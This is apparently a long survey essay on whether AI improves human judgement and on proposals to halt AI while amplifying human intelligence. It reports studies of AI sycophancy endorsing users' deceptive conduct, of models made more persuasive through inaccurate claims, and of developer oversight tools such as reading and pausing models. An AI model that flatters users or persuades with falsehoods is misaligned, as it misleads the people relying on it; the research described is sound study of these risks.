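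*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It analyses 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked alone first and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, to roughly 80%, which is eight or nine points above GPT-4o alone. Talking to Llama raised them by about 16 points, to roughly 72%, far above what either people or Llama scored alone.

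People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself. Riedl and Weidmann think this was because they could converse with it. They applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw the AI's advice and its explanation but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. In the newer one, people could question the AI, and those whose messages showed a better sense of what information it had benefited more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. The weakest participants gained most, which narrowed the gap in skill by about 59%.

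This is good evidence that how people use AI matters, but it may overstate the human contribution. A model that gets a question wrong the first time may get it right when asked to check its working, so some of the gain might not have needed a person's judgement. The study also used a 2024 model that got many of the questions wrong. The best current models would get nearly all the mathematics and physics right, leaving a human partner little to add.

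### How well people can tell whether AI is helping

People can be badly wrong about what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

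The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but after the trial the programmers still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the original group took about 18% less time with AI, and the new group about 4% less, though the margins of error on both figures include a small slowdown. METR considers these results unreliable because the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it, and others refused to take part. AI probably saved more time on the withheld tasks than on those in the trial, so the true saving was probably larger.

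Programmers may have gone on overestimating how much AI helped them after it stopped slowing them down. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic, or the trial may have made them underestimate their gains.

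Programmers misjudged the effect of AI on their work by about 40 percentage points, even though they could check the clock and whether their software worked. People who use AI to think about a moral problem get much less feedback, so their impression that it has made them wiser is very weak evidence that it has.

### What people can do when the AI is gone

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that it is easier to use AI to act as if you had some special intelligence than to become more intelligent by using it. The grandmasters who learned new concepts from AlphaZero did become better players. To find out whether ordinary users improve in this way, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

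In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. One was an ordinary chat window. The other was a tutor with instructions to protect students' learning by giving hints instead of complete answers. In practice sessions, the ordinary version raised grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had either. The tutor avoided most of this harm, but its large benefit in practice didn't lead to a clear benefit afterwards.

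Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools called Trio, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 17 percentage points lower and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

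The researchers watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people had it write all their code, and scored 39% on average. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or able programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

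Both studies used models from 2023 or 2024. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used the newer GPT-5 in three trials with 1,222 people. Participants first worked through a series of problems, with or without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The table shows how participants did on those three problems.

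| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the earlier problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. In the second trial, they tested everyone before anyone had access to the AI, and the difference in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

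In that second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same share as people who never had AI. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The people with AI had missed some practice, and they may also have resented going back to working unaided, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the effect might have gone by the next morning. It might instead build up over years of daily use, as the researchers fear. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that nobody can yet tell. AI companies can see what people do with their products, but not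 whether those people are getting better or worse at doing the same things alone.

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people in which those who read hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, compared with less than 2% for those who got no help. But a better model won't necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis, pooled many studies of students and found that using a newer version of ChatGPT made no significant difference. This suggests that the results from GPT-4 aren't entirely out of date. If students learn less because they copy the answers, a model with more accurate answers won't help.

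Somebody has to notice when a machine is wrong, even if people don't need to keep every skill they hand over to it. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the people who had used AI fell furthest behind on the questions about finding errors in code, probably because they had run into fewer errors themselves. If moral reasoning works the same way, people who let AI do most of it will be worse at recognising bad moral advice. This is a guess, because the trials covered fractions, reading and programming, but the possibility is worrying if people are expected to supervise AI's moral reasoning.

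### Moral advice

Some researchers studying how AI affects moral judgement measure whether people change their minds after reading the AI's advice, and others measure whether people think the advice is good. A few have tried to measure whether people judge better. Only this last measurement tests condition 3 directly, and it is by far the hardest to make, because researchers need some way of knowing which judgements are better.

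Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether ChatGPT's advice changed people's minds. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes favoured the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, depending on the wording. They then showed each participant one of these answers and one of two dilemmas. In the first dilemma, you can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

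People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who read an argument against it. The advice reversed the majority's opinion on pushing the stranger. It made almost no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

Participants also didn't notice how much the advice had affected them. 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if participants could set it aside, both groups should have given similar answers about how they would have judged without it. But each group's answers still leaned towards the advice it had read. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

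The effect on ordinary users is probably smaller than these results suggest. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who couldn't remember the advice were presumably less affected by it. Everyone received advice, so the experiment couldn't measure how far each argument moved people from where they started. Ikeda followed this up with two studies of 1,925 people in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024). ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's did, but it didn't affect every decision and had less influence on decisions that came from negative emotions.

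Krügel and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgement goes a little too far, since there is nothing wrong with changing your mind after reading an argument. The problem is that which argument people saw depended on chance. If one answer to the dilemma is correct, the advice must have left one group further from it than the other.

Newer models may be more consistent, which Krügel and colleagues would count as an improvement. But when advice is inconsistent, its errors partly cancel out across a population because it pushes people in different directions. A consistent adviser with a billion users would push them all the same way, and if it were wrong, fewer people would be left who disagreed and could point out the error.

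*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of moral advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas, and on average they considered GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to *The Decoder*, nuance was the only quality on which the two didn't differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told *Scientific American* that such findings need to be treated with caution because the dilemmas are so difficult.

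A reader who doesn't know the answer to a hard moral question can't easily tell which adviser does, and may judge by the writing instead. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral explanations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's explanations more highly than those written by people. But those people were university students, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* matched the styles by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies before asking for its own. Even then, it asked people which advice seemed more useful, which doesn't establish which was right.

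People's ratings can also be misleading. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading AI models for flattery and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more neutral AI.

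People who talked to the flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues compared the two versions' answers and found that the flattering one was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

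The study measured only what people said they would do. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and neither the AI nor the researchers heard the other side. But an AI that agrees with nearly everyone must be wrong in many of these conflicts, since it could reassure both people when each blames the other. The result is also a problem for Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, because if people prefer an AI that takes their side, a company that sells one that questions them will tend to lose customers.

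Riedl and Weidmann's data come closest to measuring better moral judgement, because they include moral questions with answers marked right or wrong. The questions come from a widely used test for AI models, in which the test-taker reads about two actions and decides which are clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. A correct answer is therefore one that most Americans would give. The overall gains suggest that AI might help people to give such answers, though those gains also include mathematics and physics questions. But people need a moral framework mainly for questions on which they disagree, and a test like this has to leave those out.

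### Changing beliefs and finding agreement

Researchers can more easily tell whether people's beliefs have improved when the question is factual. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each person then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99% of them true.

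This is one of the best results for the optimistic view. Many believers in conspiracy theories, who are often assumed to be beyond the reach of argument, responded to evidence once their particular reasons were answered with patience and knowledge. The result also matters for morality, since many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe or who started a war.

But the participants' beliefs became more accurate because the researchers had told the AI to argue for the truth. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who weren't sure about them. It argued against the theory with some people and for it with others. With its safety training removed, it was as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and the ordinary version did nearly as well. People liked and trusted the AI more when it supported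 the conspiracy theory. However, a second conversation could reverse the increase in belief, and GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

So an honest AI does seem to have some advantage when it argues for the truth. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, found in 2025 that a dishonest AI can make up the difference. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, from small ones that anyone can download to GPT-4.5. The researchers measured how much each conversation changed people's opinions, and used AI to check more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

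The most effective method was to fill the conversation with factual claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to what the researchers knew about each person added very little. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

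Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, so their study doesn't show whether anyone ended up with better political opinions. But it shows that someone who wants to win an argument has a reason to let a model make inaccurate claims. A political campaign could do this on purpose, and a company might do it unintentionally by training a model to give answers that people find convincing. Since apparent facts persuaded people, those who try hardest to follow the evidence may have little protection when it is false.

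AI has also helped people to agree with each other. Goertzel and Pitt had hoped in 2012 that AI moderators would one day help large numbers of people to combine their moral views. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system of roughly that kind, which they called the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It used a specially trained version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and worked like this:

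1. About five people each write down their opinion on a political question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.
2. The model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that does best when it combines those rankings.
4. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

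More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the whole project. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges thought the machine's were clearer and fairer. Participants' opinions also moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when they only read each other's views. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its numbers alone would have. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

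A 56% preference is a narrow win, and most of the mediators it beat were ordinary participants, not professionals. But the machine is much cheaper than a professional and could work with thousands of groups at once. This would help with condition 2, since groups would need less time to reach a conclusion. Current models could probably write better statements than Chinchilla did.

Tessler and colleagues measured whether people agreed, which doesn't show that their judgement improved. The machine couldn't check facts, so if everyone in a group shared a false belief, it would help them agree on a policy based on that belief. It also used only the participants' opinions. Five meat-eaters could reach a statement about farming that satisfied all of them without anyone representing the animals' interests.

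## 2023 to 2026: the proposal to halt AI and make people smarter first

In 2009 Yudkowsky refused to wait for smarter people to make AI safe, but by 2023 he recommended waiting, provided AI developers had to wait too. AI was improving quickly, and nobody had worked out how to align a superintelligence. In March 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Soon afterwards he said in a podcast interview that nobody would solve alignment in a few years, and that he hoped human intelligence enhancement would work.

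The two halves of this plan depend on each other. Amplified children would probably grow up too late unless somebody holds AI back, and governments are unlikely to sustain a halt for decades unless people have a good use for the time.

In an online discussion, Yudkowsky summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". When a researcher asked how the augmented people would solve the problem, he replied that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment harder. One reader complained that this was OpenAI's plan with people instead of AI, since both plans leave alignment to a smarter successor. Another answered that people already care about each other to some extent, whereas an AI can give good answers without caring about anyone.

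The idea reached a wider audience in January 2025, when Daniel Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky for a podcast episode called *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion of the interview, one commenter thought the idea could also help win support for a halt. The commenter argued that people who want the benefits of AGI could choose between making a "supergenius non-social alien" and making many human geniuses, and that the second is safer.

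### Telling a real solution from a false one

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the plan alongside their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online material, they say that alignment looks solvable in principle but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. They also think a researcher who believes they have a solution will probably be wrong.

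Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists now do, should feel different from thinking you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. The alchemists could survive their mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure.

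Many AI developers hope to have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to do what the best human researchers can't would already be dangerous. They add that developers have no correct answers to train it on and no reliable way to check what it proposes. The last objection applies to amplified researchers too, because ordinary people would have to trust work they couldn't follow. The plan therefore depends on people being able to judge the researchers' characters, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is easier than judging an AI's.

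They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting unworkable ideas to work. They cite Einstein as an example of what is possible because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence. But he also spent about two years defending an earlier version of the theory whose equations were wrong. Stanovich and West found that many common biases hardly varied with ability among students. There is no direct evidence for the claim about people cleverer than anyone alive, though neither of these facts refutes it.

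The standard is also very high. If a design for a safe superintelligence depends on ten separate judgements and the team is right about each one 95% of the time, the whole design is right only about 60% of the time. To reach 95% overall, the team would need to get each one right 99.5% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that nobody can carry out this plan while AI development continues. They want large numbers of amplified researchers to have years or decades to work, and don't expect them to win a six-year race against the AI industry. Their first step is therefore to shut down the AI companies, and they invite people who dislike human enhancement to support that step anyway. They see amplification as the most promising of several things to try during a halt, but are very uncertain whether it would work. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that smarter people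 might help even if they failed at alignment, by designing better treaties or speeding up medicine so much that there was less reason to rush.

The halt would give people, including those trying to settle moral questions, the long interval that condition 2 requires, but only if it lasted. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 45% chance of surviving for 40 years.

### TsviBT's case for amplification

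TsviBT works on human intelligence amplification and had always assumed it was good. In November 2025 TsviBT wrote out the reasons to expect it to reduce the risk from AGI, and began by admitting that one of them was trust in Yudkowsky's judgement.

The shortest argument applies Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. TsviBT doesn't think making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, or that today's level is likely to be the safest, and concludes that more intelligence would probably help. TsviBT says this isn't really a proof. Its first step is doubtful, since less intelligent people would take longer to build AGI. The test also treats small and large gains alike, which is a mistake if the risk follows Wei Dai's upside-down U.

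Another argument is that people want AGI mostly for what it might bring, such as cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. If millions of geniuses were already providing these, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and its developers would find it harder to justify their work in public. A richer society could also spend more on monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties.

This argument is more useful for maintaining a halt than for starting one, because the geniuses would have to grow up first. It also doesn't cover every motive for building AGI, since excellent medical care won't stop a government that fears a rival's AGI from building its own.

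TsviBT's best argument is that people may get only one chance to make AGI safe. Building an AI that does great good takes more understanding than building one that does great damage, just as surgery takes more understanding than cutting someone open. Developers who want any kind of AGI can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure. Those who want a safe one may not survive their first serious failure, so, as Bostrom had argued in 2014, they depend more on foresight. The argument is weaker if developers can learn most of what they need from the failures of AIs too weak to be dangerous.

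TsviBT also expects amplification to change AI developers' minds. Someone building AGI today can dismiss a warning by assuming that the critic doesn't understand the technology. That would be harder if thousands of obviously cleverer and better-informed people nearly all gave the same warning. They would do so only if they agreed with TsviBT about the danger.

### TsviBT's case against it

TsviBT's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, lists every reason to think amplification might make things worse. TsviBT doesn't believe all of them but says some "give me some real pause."

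The list divides AI research into two kinds. "Red" research applies enormous computing power to ideas that already work. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, often with an ordinary computer. Blue research depends more on very clever people, so amplification would probably speed it up more. It is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than a theorist with a laptop.

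Theoretical progress is a serious problem for a long halt. If theorists halved the computing power needed for AGI every two years, a system that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a 25-year halt would need about 17 by the end. The halt would have to cover theoretical research as well as data centres, and the amplified people it was meant to allow time for would make that research faster.

Regulators might also fall behind. They need time to understand the danger, explain it to the public and negotiate with other governments, and more geniuses wouldn't speed this up much. Most of the people involved are already alive, so they wouldn't benefit from changes made before birth. If AI developers got faster and regulators didn't, the developers could eventually evade regulation, as film pirates often do now.

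Extra brainpower may also help alignment research less than AI development. AI developers can test many ideas at once and combine the ones that succeed. In alignment, progress often means finding out why a whole class of solutions will fail, and researchers must understand earlier findings before adding to them. TsviBT suggests that AI development benefits from a larger number of fairly clever people, while alignment mainly needs more people who are extremely clever. If so, weak amplification would do the most harm.

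Finally, an aligned AGI takes more work to build than an unsafe one, so the unsafe one might still come first if intelligence amplification speeds up all research equally.

### How much more alignment would have to gain

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real numbers. Suppose that somebody will build an unsafe AGI in T years, and that researchers need A years to solve alignment. Amplification makes the first kind of work a times as fast and the second b times as fast. Unsafe AGI then arrives after T/a years and alignment after A/b years. Alignment comes first only if

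b/a > A/T

With A = 60 and T = 15, A/T is 4, so alignment has to speed up more than four times as much as AI development.

| Case | a | b | Years to unsafe AGI | Years to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 1 | 1 | 15 | 60 |
| Equal gains | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Alignment gains twice as much | 2 | 4 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Alignment gains five times as much | 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |

In the second and third cases amplification does harm, because it brings the catastrophe forward by seven and a half years without preventing it. The table also favours amplification by assuming that it takes effect at once. If the first amplified researchers need 25 years to grow up and unsafe AGI takes 15, the researchers arrive ten years too late to affect either number.

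A halt makes success much easier. Suppose governments stop all work towards AGI for 25 years while the children grow up, and alignment researchers carry on at their normal pace. The researchers then have 35 years of work left, so the required ratio falls from 4 to 35/15, or about 2.3. If the new adults make alignment research four times as fast and would make AI research twice as fast, the halt needs to last about 26 years in total, compared with 45 without amplification.

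But the halt fails if much AI research continues in secret, which is why Blue research matters so much. At half the normal pace, secret research would complete 12.5 of the 15 years of work needed for unsafe AGI before any amplified researcher grows up. Amplification would then double that pace, and unsafe AGI would arrive in year 27.5, about six years before alignment.

The model leaves out an important part of Yudkowsky's view. If today's researchers could never solve alignment, A is infinite, and amplification is necessary for success, not just a way to reach it sooner. The model also omits the possibility that smarter people would decide not to build AGI.

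### Clever people who don't work on AI risk

Wei Dai, who recommended IA-first in 2011, has since found a reason to doubt that approach. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he assumed his IQ was 145 and estimated that about 11 million people score higher. Almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years earlier he could suppose they hadn't thought about the risk, but he no longer finds that plausible. He now suspects that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with what he calls strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and respond sensibly. If so, amplifying intelligence could create harder problems without making humanity any better at choosing what to work on.

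Another commenter pointed out that the figure of 11 million applies the average IQ of rich countries to the whole world. If the world average is 90, the figure falls to about 1 million, and estimates based on separate regions gave several million. All of these figures are far larger than the number of people who work on AI risk.

Even if few people with IQs above 145 work on AI safety, they may still be more likely to do so than other people. If one in 1,000 of them did, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else, they would be 100 times as likely to. But the number who go into AI development instead matters more for the plan. If a million people with IQs above 145 include 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 AI developers, doubling the group in the same proportions would add 1,000 researchers and 20,000 developers. These figures are invented, but the direction of Wei Dai's worry seems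 right.

TsviBT called it a good question but still expected to conclude that amplification is very valuable. However, it would become more important to influence other traits too, and to improve the culture the children grow up in.

A related objection is that people could become more capable without becoming wiser. TsviBT imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. TsviBT replies that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should improve them.

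That may be partly true, but geneticists can select only for what they can measure. One commenter on the sequel wanted a "WQ test" for wisdom to match the IQ test, but no such test exists. If wisdom correlated with IQ at 0.3, people chosen to be three standard deviations higher in IQ would average only about 0.9 standard deviations higher in wisdom. This would not satisfy condition 3, because their power to act would have grown much faster than their judgement.

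### Would amplified people be harder to align than AI?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the plan replaces one alignment problem with a worse one. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge considers mass-producing people with IQs that could reach 300 or more, a much larger project than enhancing a team of researchers. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm in huge numbers, edit and select the embryos, and raise them in artificial wombs. At a very rough $100,000 per person, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million people. Ordinary people would soon depend on the decisions of these enhanced people.

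Millidge argues that we already know how badly human motives can turn out. People want power, pleasure and status, some are capable of planning coups, and wealth and power often make them worse. Developers also have ways of controlling an AI that nobody has with a person:

- They know which learning algorithm and data produced the AI, while scientists understand much less about how brains learn.
- They can read an AI's written reasoning, and partly decode its internal states, without the AI noticing.
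- They can choose almost everything an AI learns from, but children find their own sources of information and often reject what adults teach them.
- They can pause an AI, retrain it or restore an earlier version.
- They can copy one well-behaved AI exactly, while every person is different and has to turn out well separately.

Experiments on people would also take 20 years each. If a tenth of a generation turned out to be brilliant psychopaths, nobody would have an acceptable way to deal with them. Millidge concludes that if developers, with all these advantages, can't align AI, there is no hope of aligning amplified people.

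Yudkowsky and Soares answer that modestly smarter people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and so similar motives. But the two sides are partly discussing different projects, since a gain of 200 IQ points might change motives that a gain of 20 would not. TsviBT's limit of seven standard deviations, an IQ of about 205, is a gain of about 105 points over the average, and Yudkowsky and Soares's reassurance is less convincing at that level.

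Millidge's list mostly shows that AI is easier to inspect and correct than people are, an advantage that matters less if people start with better motives. Millidge also overstates how much developers can see, because models' written reasoning sometimes omits what influenced their answers. Millidge doesn't think human values are especially tied to human brains, since people learn their highest ideals from their culture, largely through language, and language models already understand these ideals well. But understanding morality doesn't make anyone care about it, as educated criminals show.

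*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a direct reply to Millidge, mainly argues that similar minds tend to have similar values. Present-day humans have fairly good values, so slightly modified humans who grow up in slightly modified societies should too. They would go to existing schools and join existing institutions. Change would be slow enough for people to think about each step, and no single laboratory would control all the amplified people.

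Variety may also be safer than Millidge suggests. One commenter on the reply would accept 1% of amplified people being psychopaths, because the others could deal with them. At that rate, 1,000 amplified people would include about ten psychopaths. If a developer instead made 1,000 copies of one AI that had a 1% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 1% chance that all 1,000 were dangerous, with nobody of equal ability to stop them. The human group is safer if the ten psychopaths can't overpower or deceive the other 990, which seems likely unless the psychopaths reach positions of power.

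Millidge is more persuasive about how values change. Our own values would horrify many earlier societies, and amplified people's values could move just as far from ours. Someone who says that amplified people's conclusions must be right because those people are human has no good reason to deny AI the same trust. The reply to Millidge distinguishes careful development, in which people gain understanding and approve of each change, from the replacement of their values by whatever happens to come next. The distinction is useful, but people living through a change would often find it hard to tell which was happening.

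Both sides agree that amplification would be slow. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and at least 20 more for the children to grow up, so the full effect is 40 to 50 years away. During that time, neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain to monitor amplified people, but perhaps also enough to emulate a brain or build AGI from its design. A halt this long might have to restrict some brain research too.

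### Who would get the technology

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab by amplified researchers. They think the risk is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They don't describe the institution in detail. Its members would eventually build a superintelligence that nobody else understood, so condition 4 would depend on their willingness to follow other people's moral conclusions.

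TsviBT assumes instead that everyone would have access, because limiting amplification to good people would be unfair, impractical and likely to cause conflict. Wide access would let the majority keep up with any dangerous minority, but it would also amplify future AI developers, making a halt harder to enforce. A small group could be chosen more carefully but could also take control more easily, so the plan has to accept one danger or the other.

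*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) reports that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. In March 2026, TsviBT asked effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, to support amplification in the post *New cause area*. Several readers worried about much worse than unfairness. One feared that if Bulgarians adopted the technology and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior. Another said that every such discussion drives people away because it is associated with eugenics and race science.

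TsviBT, who opposes coercion and wants the technology to be cheap and legal for everyone, replied that the children would be too varied to form a separate class. How true this is depends on the size of the gain. If amplification adds 7 points on average, an ordinary child would outscore an amplified one about 37% of the time. If it adds 30 points, this falls to about 8%, and the groups would be much easier to tell apart.

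### Who is paying for the work

Few funders support strong amplification directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants with money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made "human self-enhancement and empowerment" the theme of a grant round in 2026. The fund estimated that the round would distribute $2 million to $4 million, out of $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds that year. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. It wanted to support both technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results. TsviBT, one of the round's recommenders, was mainly interested in projects that could lead to large gains.

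The fund describes enhancement as a way for people to "keep pace with AI", both economically and ecologically. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't do this unless AI is halted. They also want to bring funders, biologists and regulators together, and have put a form on their book's website for people who can help.

The same money could raise intelligence by preventing lead poisoning. One reader of *New cause area* said that a charity called the Lead Exposure Elimination Project raises people's IQ for less than $1 a point. At that price, $4 million would buy at least 4 million points, spread in small amounts over a very large number of people. TsviBT agreed that this would be a fantastic use of money if the figure is right, but wanted more people at the very top of the intelligence range, and pointed out that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated.

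TsviBT argues that faster amplification research would help even if AGI probably comes first. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within 15 years, having amplification in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, the chance that it first arrives in that decade is about 6%, so the estimate holds only if amplified people would prevent the disaster in about one case in six. That is possible, but many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, which makes the benefit smaller unless governments impose a halt.

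TsviBT guessed in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop strong reprogenetics in five to ten years, not counting the time the children would need to grow up. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round would cover between 0.2% and 2% of that amount.

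## 2025 to 2026: how much time is left, and who should settle the moral questions

More money could speed up the laboratory work on strong reprogenetics, but the first children would still need about two decades to grow up. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI overtakes the best human minds, and in late 2026 some prominent forecasters made their estimates of that date much earlier. Their forecasts also matter for condition 2, that people have long enough to reach moral conclusions and act on them.

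### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Just over six more doublings at that pace would bring horizons to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028.

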